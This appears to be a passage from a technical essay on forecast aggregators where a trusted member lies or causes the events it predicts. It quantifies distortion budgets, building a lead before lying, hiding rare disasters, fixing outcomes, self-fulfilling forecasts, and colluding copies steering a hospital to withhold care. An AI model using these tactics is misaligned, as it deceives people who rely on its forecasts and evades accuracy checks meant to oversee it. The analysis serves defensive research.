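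This assumption is hard to satisfy where people use aggregators. Aggregators weight members by their records because past accuracy is evidence of future accuracy. For the same reason, a member unsure of its rival's skill will treat the rival's bad first round as evidence of more bad rounds to come, which violates belief independence.

### Hearing from one member at a time

Sometimes the aggregator sees only the report of the member it chooses. Mortazavi and colleagues give the example of an agency that pays one forecaster \$1,000 to research each event and hears nothing from the others. A forecaster then earns more money by being chosen again, and the agency has much less information to learn from.

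Freeman and colleagues adapted their linear rule to this case by estimating the unobserved losses and sometimes choosing a member at random. They proved that the adapted rule's regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. Mortazavi and colleagues proved that this particular rule can't do better in the worst case, whatever its settings. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, whereas $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate with honest members, is 1,000.

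It was therefore unclear whether truthfulness itself caused the slower rate. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, showed that it doesn't, at least for members that look one round ahead. They subtracted a small correction from each observed loss, which kept the update linear and therefore truthful, and reduced the regret to order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$. Another of their rules removes the logarithm, matching the best possible rate for honest members. For members that plan further ahead, the method of Komiyama and colleagues has regret of order $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}\log T$. They suspect, but haven't proved, that the power of two-thirds is unavoidable in that case.

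### Members that act together

Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that in their model, the proper scoring rules that make individuals honest also make honesty the best strategy for a group that coordinates its reports to maximize its members' total weight. The group's expected total is the sum of its members' expected weights, and each term is largest when that member reports its belief. The linear rule has a similar property for members that look one round ahead. If the group's total weight is $s$, member $i$'s loss changes the group's next total by $-\eta w_i(1-s)\ell_i$, so each member helps the group most by minimizing its own expected loss.

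This result evaluates each member's weight under that member's own belief, so it doesn't cover what members can gain by coordinating their reports. Suppose two members with equal weight believe 0.6 and 0.8 and agree to share whatever weight they earn. If they report their beliefs, their quadratic losses add up to 0.20 if the event happens and 1.00 if it doesn't. If both report the average, 0.7, the totals are 0.18 and 0.98. In either case, they gain weight and the rest of the pool loses it. The combined forecast for that round doesn't change, because their reports still average 0.7, but they will have slightly more weight in the next round.

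Bayes' rule removes this gain but allows a different one. Under that rule, a group's total weight after a round depends only on its weighted average forecast, so a group that shares its weight is equivalent to one large member. Suppose nine members each have a tenth of the weight and believe the chance of rain is 0.8, and the remaining tenth is on a forecast of 0.5. If each of the nine maximises the expected logarithm of its own weight, they each report about 0.797, and the combined forecast is 0.767. If they act together to maximise the expected logarithm of their total weight, they report 0.675, and the combined forecast falls to 0.658.

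## How far a trusted member can distort the forecast

Under Bayes' rule, how far D can distort the forecast depends mainly on C, the honest member with the same information. While C is in the pool, the combined forecast's total extra loss stays below a fixed limit, whatever D and the others report. Truthful rules don't limit what D does once it starts using its weight to distort the forecast.

### The distortion budget

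The bound from the shared update rule limits how far C can distort the forecast. If $w_C$ is C's starting weight, the combined forecast's total log loss can exceed C's by at most $\ln(1/w_C)$.

The bound limits the total loss that D can add across all rounds. Each update multiplies C's weight by $p_C(y)/P(y)$, so the logarithm of C's weight rises by the combined forecast's extra log loss compared with C's. Any extra loss that D causes therefore raises C's weight, which can't exceed one. If C starts with a weight of 0.01, D can cause at most 4.61 nats of extra loss in total. If C starts with one millionth, the limit is 13.8 nats, only three times as much.

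The table converts 4.61 nats into rounds for a coin that C knows to be fair. The last column gives the longest average time that any strategy can hold the combined forecast at the stated value.

| Combined forecast of heads | Average extra loss per round (nats) | Longest average duration (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 23,000 |
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 916 |
| 0.60 | 0.0204 | 226 |
| 0.70 | 0.0872 | 53 |
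| 0.90 | 0.511 | 9 |

The penalty for distorting the forecast grows roughly with the square of the error. For about the same total penalty, a member can move the forecast by one percentage point for 23,000 rounds or by ten points for 226 rounds, and the smaller distortion adds up to ten times as much movement. A member that profits from every point in every round therefore gains more by distorting the forecast slightly over many rounds.

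### A small lie and a large one

Suppose D holds 0.99 of the weight, C holds 0.01, and D wants people to believe that the fair coin lands heads 60% of the time. C's report of 0.5 pulls the average down slightly, so D reports 0.601. D then loses 0.021 nats a round relative to C. D's lead is $\ln 99$, or 4.60 nats, so the two have equal weight after about 220 rounds. By then the same report moves the forecast only to 0.55.

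How long D keeps its lead can vary a lot by chance. It has lost the lead by round 100 in about one run in ten, and it is still ahead after 400 rounds in about one in six.

Suppose D cares about a single toss and reports 0.01 for heads. The combined forecast falls to about 0.015, so anyone who trusts it would accept odds of 66 to 1 against heads, which happens half the time. If the coin lands heads, D's odds against C fall from 99:1 to 1.98:1. Log loss penalizes even one bad forecast heavily, as *Soft-Bayes* (2019) points out, and this one uses 3.5 of the 4.6 nats. But D still has 66% of the weight. If the coin lands tails, D looks more reliable than before, and its odds rise to 196:1.

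If D is caught, it can't regain weight from C by behaving well afterwards, because identical forecasts leave their odds at 1.98:1. D can regain weight only from members that forecast worse than it does.

D could try to recover by gambling on forecasts that differ from C's. But if C reports the true probabilities, D's expected odds after any round equal its odds before that round, whatever D reports. D therefore has at most a 2% chance of ever getting from 1.98:1 back to 99:1. If D told a second lie like the first and heads came up again, its odds would fall to 0.04:1.

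### Stakes and private information

D's budget is measured in nats, and a given lie uses the same number of nats whether the event is trivial or important. Like the creatures in the universal mixture, D can therefore save its budget for a round in which the damage will be large.

Rare disasters are especially easy to hide. Suppose a dam has a one in a thousand chance of failing each day. C reports this, but D, with 99% of the weight, reports one in a million. The combined forecast is about one in 91,000, which is 91 times too low. D gains 0.001 nats on C each day the dam holds, so D has the better record until the first failure. The dam has a 37% chance of surviving the first 1,000 days, by which time the ratio of D's weight to C's has risen from 99:1 to about 269:1. A failure then cuts the ratio to 0.27:1, too late for the combined forecast to warn of that failure.

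*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) argues that a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% should cause much less concern than a rise from one in a billion to 1%, since people have usually kept the worst events very unlikely for good reason.

The budget also barely limits D if no honest member has comparable information. Suppose C always reports 0.5, while D can tell each round which of two outcomes has a 90% chance. By forecasting honestly, D gains an average of 0.37 nats a round on C. D lost 3.91 nats when the large lie went wrong, which it can recover in about eleven rounds. It could therefore tell such a lie every dozen rounds or so indefinitely and keep its lead. The bound still holds, but it guarantees only that the combined forecast will do about as well as C's nearly uninformative one.

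D can also increase its lead before distorting the forecast. If it forecasts this well for 200 rounds, its lead grows by 74 nats. Suppose the two then forecast fair coins, about which C knows as much as D. D could report 0.601 for about 3,750 rounds before C caught up, compared with 220 without the added lead. This is consistent with the bound, which applies to total loss from the start, because D's earlier forecasts had reduced the aggregator's loss by many nats.

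### Fixed share

A trusted member that starts to lie looks to the aggregator like a change in which member is best. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, designed an update for such changes. Their method, now called fixed share, first applies Bayes' rule to get a provisional weight $\tilde w_i$. Each of the $N$ members then gives away a fraction $\alpha$ of its weight, divided equally among the others. The new weight is

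$$w_i'=\frac{\alpha}{N-1}+\left(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\alpha\right)\tilde w_i.$$

No member's weight can fall below $\alpha/(N-1)$. With two members and $\alpha=0.01$, C always keeps at least 1%, so D's lead cannot exceed 4.6 nats and D cannot build up the 74-nat reserve. D also loses weight while its reports match C's, because the gap between D's weight and an equal share shrinks by 2% a round, halving every 34 rounds.

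The same floor lets a member regain weight after lying. Suppose a lie reduces D's weight to 0.01. If D then copies C's forecasts, its weight recovers to 0.25 after 34 rounds and 0.44 after 100, and it can lie again. Bayes' rule limits the total distortion D can cause over all time. Fixed share starts with a smaller limit, but D can cause more distortion each time its weight recovers, so the total has no limit over an endless run.

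The method also costs accuracy when nobody lies. Herbster and Warmuth compare the aggregator with the best sequence of members, chosen in hindsight, that uses one member for each of $m$ consecutive blocks of rounds. Under log loss, the aggregator's extra loss over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\ln N+(m-1)\ln\frac{N-1}{\alpha}-(T-m)\ln(1-\alpha).$$

If there are two members, $\alpha=0.01$, and the same member is best throughout 1,000 rounds, this comes to 10.7 nats, compared with a guarantee of 0.69 nats under Bayes' rule. Each time the best member changes, it grows by about 4.6 nats.

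What matters for D's victims is the loss from the moment it starts lying. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, calculated the worst case exactly for every interval of rounds. They allow the rate to vary over time. From round $t_1$ to round $t_2$, the aggregator's extra loss compared with any one member can reach

$$-\ln\left(\frac{\alpha_{t_1}}{N-1}\prod_{t=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\alpha_t)\right)$$

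and no more. In the worst case, the good member has just suffered an infinite loss, and then every other member does so in each round of the interval.

The table applies this formula to two members. The middle column gives the extra loss, beyond the worst case for Bayes' rule, when one member is best for all 10,000 rounds. The last column gives the most the aggregator can lose to C in round 10,000 alone.

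| Sharing rate in round $t$ | Cost in accuracy by round 10,000 (nats) | Largest loss to C in round 10,000 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayes' rule) | 0 | No fixed limit |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 |
| $1/t$ | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| $1/t^2$ | 0.7 | 18.4 |

A rate that falls as $1/t^2$ adds almost nothing to the aggregator's loss, but the longer D waits before lying, the lower C's guaranteed weight falls and the larger D's possible lead becomes. A constant rate removes this advantage of waiting, but it adds about 0.01 nats of loss per round.

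No rule avoids this trade-off. Adamskiy and colleagues prove that, for any method, some version of fixed share has worst-case losses at least as low on every interval. Even dropping all guarantees for the early rounds improves those for later rounds by at most a constant. Adding virtual members that start forecasting late and repeatedly restarting the aggregator are both forms of fixed share with particular sharing rates.

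### Regularised Bayes and the switching rule

Easley and colleagues propose a regularised Bayesian update that adds a small amount to every weight after each round. With $K$ hypotheses, it is

$$w_i'=\frac{\tilde w_i+\varepsilon_t}{1+K\varepsilon_t},\qquad \varepsilon_t=\frac{1}{t^2}.$$

They apply it to the hypotheses of a single learner, but the formula works equally well for members of a pool. It is fixed share with a sharing rate of $(K-1)\varepsilon_t/(1+K\varepsilon_t)$, so it belongs with the last row of the table. If the true distribution is among the hypotheses and never changes, regret stays below a constant with high probability. If it switches between hypotheses a fixed number of times, regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

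Suppose it rains on 70% of days for 1,000 days, and D reports 0.7 while C reports 0.5. The chance of rain then drops to 50%, but D keeps reporting 0.7 to keep people at home. If D and C started with equal weight, D's lead in log weight under Bayes' rule is about 82 nats by then, and C needs about 940 more days to catch up. The regularised update keeps C's weight above roughly one in a million, so C catches up within about 160 days on average.

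Easley and colleagues' other method is a switching rule for a pool in which every hypothesis is wrong. It follows the Bayesian mixture while running a no-regret algorithm alongside it on the same outcomes. Let $D_t$ be the mixture's total log loss minus the algorithm's after $t$ rounds. The aggregator permanently switches to the algorithm when $D_t$ reaches

$$b_t=\ln\frac1\Delta\,\sqrt{2t\,\ln\frac{\pi^2t^2}{6\,\delta\,w_{\min}}}.$$

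Here $\Delta$ is the smallest probability any forecast may give, $w_{\min}$ is the smallest starting weight, and $\delta$ controls the risk of a false alarm. For a run of $T$ rounds, the paper sets $\delta=1/T$. If the truth is in the pool, the chance of a mistaken switch is at most $1/T$, and the expected regret rises by at most $\ln(1/\Delta)$. In the worst case, the aggregator's regret exceeds the algorithm's by at most $b_T+\ln(1/\Delta)$.

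This rule can help where the distortion budget fails, because the fallback learns from outcomes and doesn't need an honest member. But the threshold for switching is very high. With two hypotheses of equal starting weight, a smallest allowed probability of 0.1 and a run of 10,000 rounds, it reaches about 1,750 nats by the end. Holding the forecast at 0.6 for a fair coin adds only about 200 nats of loss over the whole run, so it never triggers a switch. A mixture that falls behind the algorithm by half a nat every round keeps control for about 1,030 rounds.

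Switching permanently to the fallback stops a caught liar from returning, but it also removes every good forecaster in the pool. The fallback uses only past outcomes, so it can't replace a forecaster who has current information.

### Betting a fraction of the Kelly amount

Members can also change the budget by betting less. A trader who bets a fraction $c$ of the amount Kelly recommends behaves, as Beygelzimer and colleagues show, like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is

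$$p'=c\,p+(1-c)P,$$

a mixture of its own belief and the market price. If everyone uses the same fraction, the price is still the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, and wealth changes according to

$$w_i'=w_i\left(1-c+c\,\frac{p_i(y)}{P(y)}\right).$$

A trader can then lose at most the fraction $c$ of its wealth in one round, even if it gave the outcome zero probability. This protects honest traders from bad luck, but also protects D. Suppose C and D both bet a fifth of the Kelly amount. D's large lie moves the price to 0.015 as before, but if the coin lands heads, D's odds fall to about 12:1 instead of 2:1. With the small lie, D keeps its lead for roughly 700 rounds instead of 220.

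Small bets can make the market price more accurate when no trader knows the true probability. Kets, Pennock and colleagues simulated two traders in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*. One believed an event had a 0.3 chance of happening and the other believed 0.8, while the true chance was 0.6. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds, and they averaged the results from the last 10,000 rounds over 1,000 runs. With full Kelly bets, the trader at 0.8 took all the wealth and the price settled at 0.8. With bets of 1% of the Kelly amount, both traders survived and the average price was close to 0.6.

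If D is the trader at 0.8 and reports that number for its own reasons, full Kelly betting lets it keep the price at 0.8 permanently. With very small bets, D holds about 60% of the wealth on average, but the errors of the trader at 0.3 offset D's distortion.

*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* explains why the balance lasts. In its example, the true probability is 0.5, and two traders with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.7 each give their own belief a weight of 0.2 and the market price a weight of 0.8. If the first trader gains nearly all the wealth, the price falls to about 0.4. The second trader's mixed belief is then 0.46, which is closer to the truth than the first trader's 0.4, so the second trader starts gaining wealth. If the second trader becomes too rich, the price rises to about 0.7, and the first trader gains wealth because its mixed belief of 0.64 is now closer to the truth.

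The paper proves that as traders give less and less weight to their own beliefs, the price's average relative entropy from the truth tends to zero. The result holds only if the traders' beliefs lie on both sides of the truth. If they all err in the same direction, the market does no better than its most accurate trader, so small bets can't correct a distortion they all share.

Whether the average price is right depends on how small the bets are. Kets and colleagues conjecture that it approaches the true probability as the fraction bet tends to zero, and their simulations support this. Bottazzi and Giachini (2019) find in *Far from the madding crowd* that prices in fractional Kelly markets generally don't converge to the truth, even on average. But when more than one trader survives, the average price loses less information than any single trader's belief.

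These results concern traders with fixed beliefs, so they don't cover a D that forecasts accurately until an important day and then lies once. D loses less from that lie when bets are small.

Small bets also make the price noisier. When Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation of 100 traders with bets of a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price was still swinging with recent outcomes after 150 rounds. It closely followed a weighted average of past outcomes in which each round counts 4% less than the one after it, so it mostly reflected the last few dozen rounds.

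A trader can update its fraction over time. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest treating its own belief and the market price as two members of a small pool and reweighting them by Bayes' rule. A trader who starts with equal weights can lose at most half its wealth, by the same bound that limits D. An honest trader with poor information could use this to stay in the market until it learns something useful. Until then it mostly repeats the price, so it does little to correct a distortion.

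### Acting only when the leading members agree

All the rules so far average the members' forecasts, so a member with 99% of the weight can move the result almost anywhere in a single round. Cohen and colleagues instead require the leading members to agree. They study a program that learns to imitate a person, the demonstrator, by watching the person act. The members are models of the demonstrator's behavior, and Bayes' rule sets their weights.

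The program ranks the models by weight and keeps model $n$ if

$$w_n\ge\kappa\sum_{m\le n}w_m,$$

where $\kappa$ is a small number chosen in advance. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any kept model gives to that action. It acts with those probabilities, which may add up to less than one, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the demonstrator goes left or right with equal probability. C reports 0.5 for left and D reports 0.01. If $\kappa$ is at most 0.01, the program keeps both. It goes left on its own with probability 0.01, goes right on its own with probability 0.5, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.49. The demonstrator goes right half the time when asked, so the overall probability of going right is 0.745. A program that followed the weighted average would go right with probability 0.985.

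As long as the program keeps a model with the true probabilities, it never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. Asking for help can raise an action's total probability, but only to at most $1+\theta$ times the demonstrator's, where $\theta$ is the probability of asking. D can therefore make a bad action at most twice as likely in any one round as it would be under the demonstrator, and it can't make the program do something the demonstrator would never do. It can, however, force the program to ask for help.

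D can't do that forever either, because each of the demonstrator's answers is evidence about who is right. If $\kappa$ is 0.001, the large lie gets D excluded after about seven answers on average. The small lie takes about 550 answers, or roughly 5,500 rounds, because the program asks in only about 10% of rounds. Once D is excluded, the program relies on C alone and stops asking. D can't return, because the weights change only when the demonstrator chooses.

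The protection fails if bad luck excludes C first. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of this ever happening is at most $\kappa/w_C$. If C's starting weight $w_C$ is 0.01, the chance is at most 10% for $\kappa=0.001$ and 1% for $\kappa=0.0001$. A smaller $\kappa$ also keeps more bad models, so the program asks more often. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting $\kappa$ a few orders of magnitude below the true model's starting weight, which the user has to estimate.

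They also prove that the program asks less and less. If there are $A$ possible actions and the true model starts with weight $w$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\theta_t^3\right]\le\frac{A}{\kappa^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

With two actions, $\kappa=0.001$ and $w=0.01$, the right side is about 4.8 trillion, so a program could query in every round for that many rounds without breaking the bound. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\kappa^3$ unfortunate and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

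Another theorem bounds the probability of a bad event over a whole run, provided the event would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge and the world doesn't respond to who chose each action. The bound contains the same large constant, so with the numbers above, even for a single round, it falls below 1 only if the demonstrator would have had a probability below about $10^{-7300}$ of causing the event.

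In practice the method can need far less help. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a made-up travel agency, where the program learned to choose restaurant features for three demanding clients. It had about half a million models to choose from and a $\kappa$ of $10^{-14}$. A client would quit if the recommendations began to look clearly different from what they wanted. Over 32,768 time steps, including about 12,300 requests, the program asked for help an average of 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

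The method suits actions better than forecasts because it needs someone who can take over when the models disagree, and an aggregator that forecasts tomorrow's weather has nobody to ask. It could publish the range of its leading members' forecasts instead of a single number. Readers would then see that C and D disagree, but they would have to decide for themselves which forecast to believe.

The guarantees also require one of the models to match the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. They think a close approximation would plausibly be enough if it rarely produces the bad events, but they haven't proved this.

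## Members that can change the outcomes they forecast

In the last few examples, D lost accuracy whenever it distorted the forecast, because it couldn't change how the coin landed. The survival theorems also take outcomes as given. If D can change the event, it can get what it wants and still be accurate.

### Fixing one toss in ten

Suppose C and D start with equal weight and forecast tosses of a fair coin, but D can secretly fix one toss in ten. On those tosses it reports 0.99 for the side it has chosen, and on the rest it reports 0.5. C always reports 0.5. The ordinary tosses don't change the ratio of their weights, but each fixed toss multiplies D's odds against C by

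$$\frac{0.99}{0.50}=1.98.$$

Ten fixed tosses multiply the odds by $1.98^{10}$, or about 930. After 100 tosses, D has 99.9% of the weight.

D gains the same amount whether it fixes heads or tails, so it can pick the side it prefers for other reasons. Pursuing its own ends therefore increases its lead, whereas in the earlier examples it reduced it. D can also use this lead to lie about other events. The large lie about a fair coin lost D 3.91 nats when it went wrong, and six fixed tosses make up for that. D has to be good at fixing, because a failed fix loses the same 3.91 nats.

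A member gains more weight by causing an event that the others consider unlikely. If C gives an event a probability of 0.001, and D reports 0.99 and then makes it happen, D's odds rise by a factor of 990, slightly more than they would from ten fixed tosses.

All of this is consistent with the theorems. The survival results favour the member that gave the highest probability to what happened, which is D. The bound on the aggregator's extra loss still holds because it covers sequences picked by an adversary, and D is now picking the sequence. The combined forecast even becomes more accurate, since D's weight pulls it close to 0.99 on the fixed tosses, where that forecast is correct.

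C can learn to predict the interference. If D fixes every tenth toss to land heads, C can notice the pattern and report 0.99 on those tosses too. Fixed tosses then stop raising D's odds. If C gave this pattern a prior probability of 10%, D's odds could never rise more than tenfold, however many tosses it fixed.

This works only if there is a pattern to learn. If D picks the tosses and the sides at random and keeps its choices secret, C's best forecast is still 0.5, even if C knows D's strategy, so D keeps gaining an average of 0.068 nats per toss. D's power over the coin works like private information, except that D can produce more of it at will. C could copy D's reports if the aggregator published them early, but it would then also copy D's lies. Even when C can predict D's choices, this protects only C's weight and doesn't stop D from controlling how the coin lands.

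### Forecasts that affect the event

D acted on the coin directly, which a member can do without any weight. A member can also influence an event through the published forecast, if people respond to it, but the member first needs enough weight to change the forecast.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank judges that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Performative power is the extent to which a predictor can change people's behaviour this way. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms with high performative power can steer people towards outcomes more profitable for the firms.

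Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a biased coin. In the simplest case, if the published forecast of heads is $\tfrac12+\theta$, the chance of heads is

$$\tfrac12+\mu+\varepsilon\theta,$$

where $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the coin responds to the forecast. A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best forecast of the outcomes that it produces itself. Here that requires $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. The forecast with the lowest squared loss is a different one, $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table sets both $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ to 0.2.

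| Forecast | Published chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.188 |
| Lowest loss | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.183 |

The forecast with the lowest loss is wrong by nearly seven percentage points. It has the lowest loss despite this error because it makes the coin more likely to land heads, which makes the tosses easier to predict.

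A forecaster that keeps retraining on recent outcomes settles at 0.75 instead of this forecast. If it starts at 0.70, heads comes up 74% of the time, so it moves to 0.74, then to 0.748, and so on. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point under certain conditions on the loss, if small changes in the model affect the outcomes little enough. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. They also show that, under similar conditions, stable points lie near the points with the lowest loss. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which stable points are arbitrarily far from the lowest-loss points, and one in which retraining ends at the highest possible loss.

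Accuracy weighting also favours the stable forecast in this example. Suppose a member that always reports 0.833 has nearly all the weight, and another always reports 0.75. The coin lands heads 76.7% of the time, which is closer to 0.75, so the smaller member gains about 0.014 nats a round on the larger one. The larger member has made the coin more predictable, but this also improves the smaller one's score because both are scored on the same tosses.

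Competition helps less when more than one forecast can come true. Suppose an aggregator forecasts whether banks will fail, one bank per round. If the published forecast is above 0.5, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.9. Otherwise it fails with probability 0.1. D reports 0.9 and C reports 0.1. If D has 40% of the weight, the published forecast is 0.42, most banks survive, and D loses an average of 1.76 nats a round to C. If D has 60%, the published forecast is 0.58, most banks fail, and D gains an average of 1.76 nats a round on C. D can therefore forecast honestly until it has more than half the weight and then start the bank runs, and no distortion budget limits it.

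An honest C that understands the depositors will see that the published forecast will exceed 0.5, so it will report 0.9 as well. That preserves C's weight but doesn't protect the banks. C could protect them only by reporting a number it believes to be false, and only if it had enough weight to bring the average down.

### The Predict-O-Matic

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a short story about these problems by Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher. In it, a machine is trained only to reduce its prediction error. An intern points out that people will act on the machine's answers, so several answers could each come true, and the machine will need some way to choose among them. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's answers closer to what has already happened, which differs from rewarding it for making something happen.

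An economist then compares the inside of the machine to a prediction market, in which competing parts gain influence by forecasting well. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes the argument that follows, which is that anyone who can cause a disturbance has an incentive to bet on it and then cause it. They could do this by assassination or by running a company into the ground, though "you could flood the streets with jelly beans" instead. At the end, a part of the machine that "thinks strategically" explains that the learning algorithm keeps it because it supplies useful information, which more than makes up for the inaccuracies it introduces for its own purposes. D was in the same position when it knew more than C and could recover from a lie within a dozen rounds.

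One worry in the story is that the machine will make the world dull, since even a permanent tyranny would be "a nice reliable outcome" and therefore easy to predict. The opposite worry is that its parts will make the world chaotic. Which one applies depends on whether the score is absolute or relative. A single predictor minimizing its total loss benefits from predictable events, while a member maximizing its weight benefits from events that it can predict and its rivals can't, such as the one to which they gave a probability of one in a thousand.

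One of the real cases in the same collection is an election-forecasting problem much like the one with the banks. According to an analysis it quotes, a pollster can always publish some prediction that will come true without changing who wins. But there may be another prediction that would also come true and would make the other candidate win.

A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. In the summer of 2014, one projection gave up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. The actual number was far lower, partly because the projection helped prompt the international response. An aggregator that scored the projection against the actual number of cases would have reduced the forecaster's weight, even though the warning had helped prevent cases.

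### Whether training rewards influence

The story led to an argument about whether a machine trained to predict would learn to do any of this. John Maxwell offered a \$100 prize to the first person who could explain clearly what might go wrong with a machine he called a dualist. Such a machine may have data about itself, but it treats them like any other data. Those data don't include the prediction it is about to make, because it hasn't made it yet. Maxwell gave the example of a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued, realises that publishing this view would make the price fall, and looks for something to write that will still be true after people have read it. He saw no reason for a predictor to take this extra step by default.

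Evan Hubinger answered that training favours simple models. If the data contain enough about the predictor, it will need a model of how it makes predictions. Reusing the machinery that makes those predictions is simpler than having a separate model, so he expected training to produce a predictor that recognises itself. Maxwell replied that a program doesn't automatically know its own code, just as people don't understand neuroscience merely because they have brains.

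Demski thought the machine might come to make self-fulfilling forecasts without searching for them. He imagined a person who keeps asking the machine what he will do next and often follows the answer. The machine learns which patterns recur, including those that work well as suggestions, and the person becomes more predictable. Another participant made a similar point with a simple model. If the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens otherwise. If it predicts B, B always happens. A Bayesian machine that samples its predictions from the frequencies it has learned ends up always predicting B, even though it does not model its own effect on the outcome.

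Much of the disagreement was about the training set-up. If the machine learns from a fixed set of past events, its answers can't change the data, and a self-fulfilling forecast earns no reward. If it publishes forecasts, waits to see what happens and learns from the result, training can select for forecasts that come true because people heard them. Maxwell said the second set-up was closer to reinforcement learning and wasn't the design he had in mind. Demski didn't endorse any of his characters' predictions, and thought many learning algorithms would cycle without ever reaching a self-fulfilling forecast.

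*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four ways influence could still be rewarded. A model might search for the prediction with the best expected score. It might learn from historical data and then carry its habits into a setting where its predictions affect outcomes. Developers might train it by a method other than following gradients. Or some other process, such as economic competition, might select among models. An accuracy-weighted aggregator is a clear example of the last. Its update uses actual outcomes, including those that members caused, so it rewards D for fixing tosses whether or not D's own training did.

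### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson looks for a way to score predictors without rewarding them for influencing outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No published forecast can be right, because anything over 70% lowers the risk to 20% and anything else leaves it at 90%. The most accurate forecast is exactly 70%, which has an average log loss of 0.44 nats, while any forecast that triggers the extra care has an average loss above 1.03. A perfectly trained predictor would therefore forecast 70%, so these patients would not get the extra care and 90% of them would die instead of 20%.

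The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one for each course of action, and choose the action that looks better, but it can check only the forecast for the action it takes. Honest forecasts have an average loss of 0.33 nats without extra care and 0.50 with it, because the outcome is easier to predict for a patient with a 90% chance of dying than for one with a 20% chance. The predictor therefore does best to claim that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds extra care, and nobody finds out that the claim was false. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always picks the action with the best forecast, a single predictor will sometimes have an incentive to mislead in this way under any symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that doesn't treat some outcomes as better than others.

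Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and pay each one only for doing better than the rest. With $n$ predictors, predictor $i$ receives

$$S_i=s(p_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(p_j),$$

where $s$ is an ordinary proper score for the action taken. The payments sum to zero. If everybody is honest, each predictor's expected payment is zero whichever action the hospital takes, so nobody gains by steering it towards the more predictable patient.

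The rule also rewards a predictor for exposing another's lie. Suppose one predictor says that extra care leads to a 95% chance of death and the other truthfully says 20%. The hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each action, so it gives the care. The honest predictor gains an average of 1.91 nats, and the liar loses the same amount. A lie that makes a bad action look good is tested as soon as the hospital takes that action. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and that among symmetric rules only zero-sum ones of this form can achieve this for every set of preferences.

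Averaging the forecasts also works with two predictors if the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition, but it can fail with three or more. A single honest predictor may not be able to raise the average enough for the decision-maker to choose the best action if all the others understate how good it is, and a forecast for an action nobody takes is not rewarded. The same could happen in any aggregator that averages its members' forecasts.

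Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, but accuracy weighting partly creates them. With two members, Bayes' rule changes their log odds by $\ln p_D(y)-\ln p_C(y)$, which equals Hudson's payment under the log score. This is why the member at 0.833 gained nothing from making the coin more predictable.

The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, but C didn't know them when D fixed tosses in secret. It also assumes that predictors affect outcomes only through the decision-maker's choice of action, and that they care only about their scores. If two copies of a model both preferred that the hospital withhold care, both could claim 95%. Each would still receive zero, and neither would give up its preferred outcome for the 1.91 nats it could earn by telling the truth.

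Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences tended to choose the actions with the best forecasts. The training deliberately let the model learn from its effect on the user's choice. Without correction, the model became better at forecasting the action the user took and worse at forecasting the others, because it learned to steer the user towards predictable actions, and the user's benefit stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy rose for all actions and the user's benefit kept growing.

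A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer. Scoring it against an identical copy reduced steering about as well as removing the reward for it. Scoring two slightly different predictions from the same model against each other reduced steering faster and more completely, perhaps because the more accurate prediction then gained if the user chose the action it described. The simulation is far simpler than any real decision, and Hudson writes that differences in what predictors know are a problem for further work.

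### Traders who can affect the result

Companies have run prediction markets in which employees bet on, for example, whether a project will finish on time. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, model such a market in which each trader can also help or hinder the project, at a cost that rises with the effort. Optimists bet that the project will succeed and then work to help it, while pessimists bet against it and hinder it. Much of their effort cancels out, so they bear its cost with little effect on the outcome.

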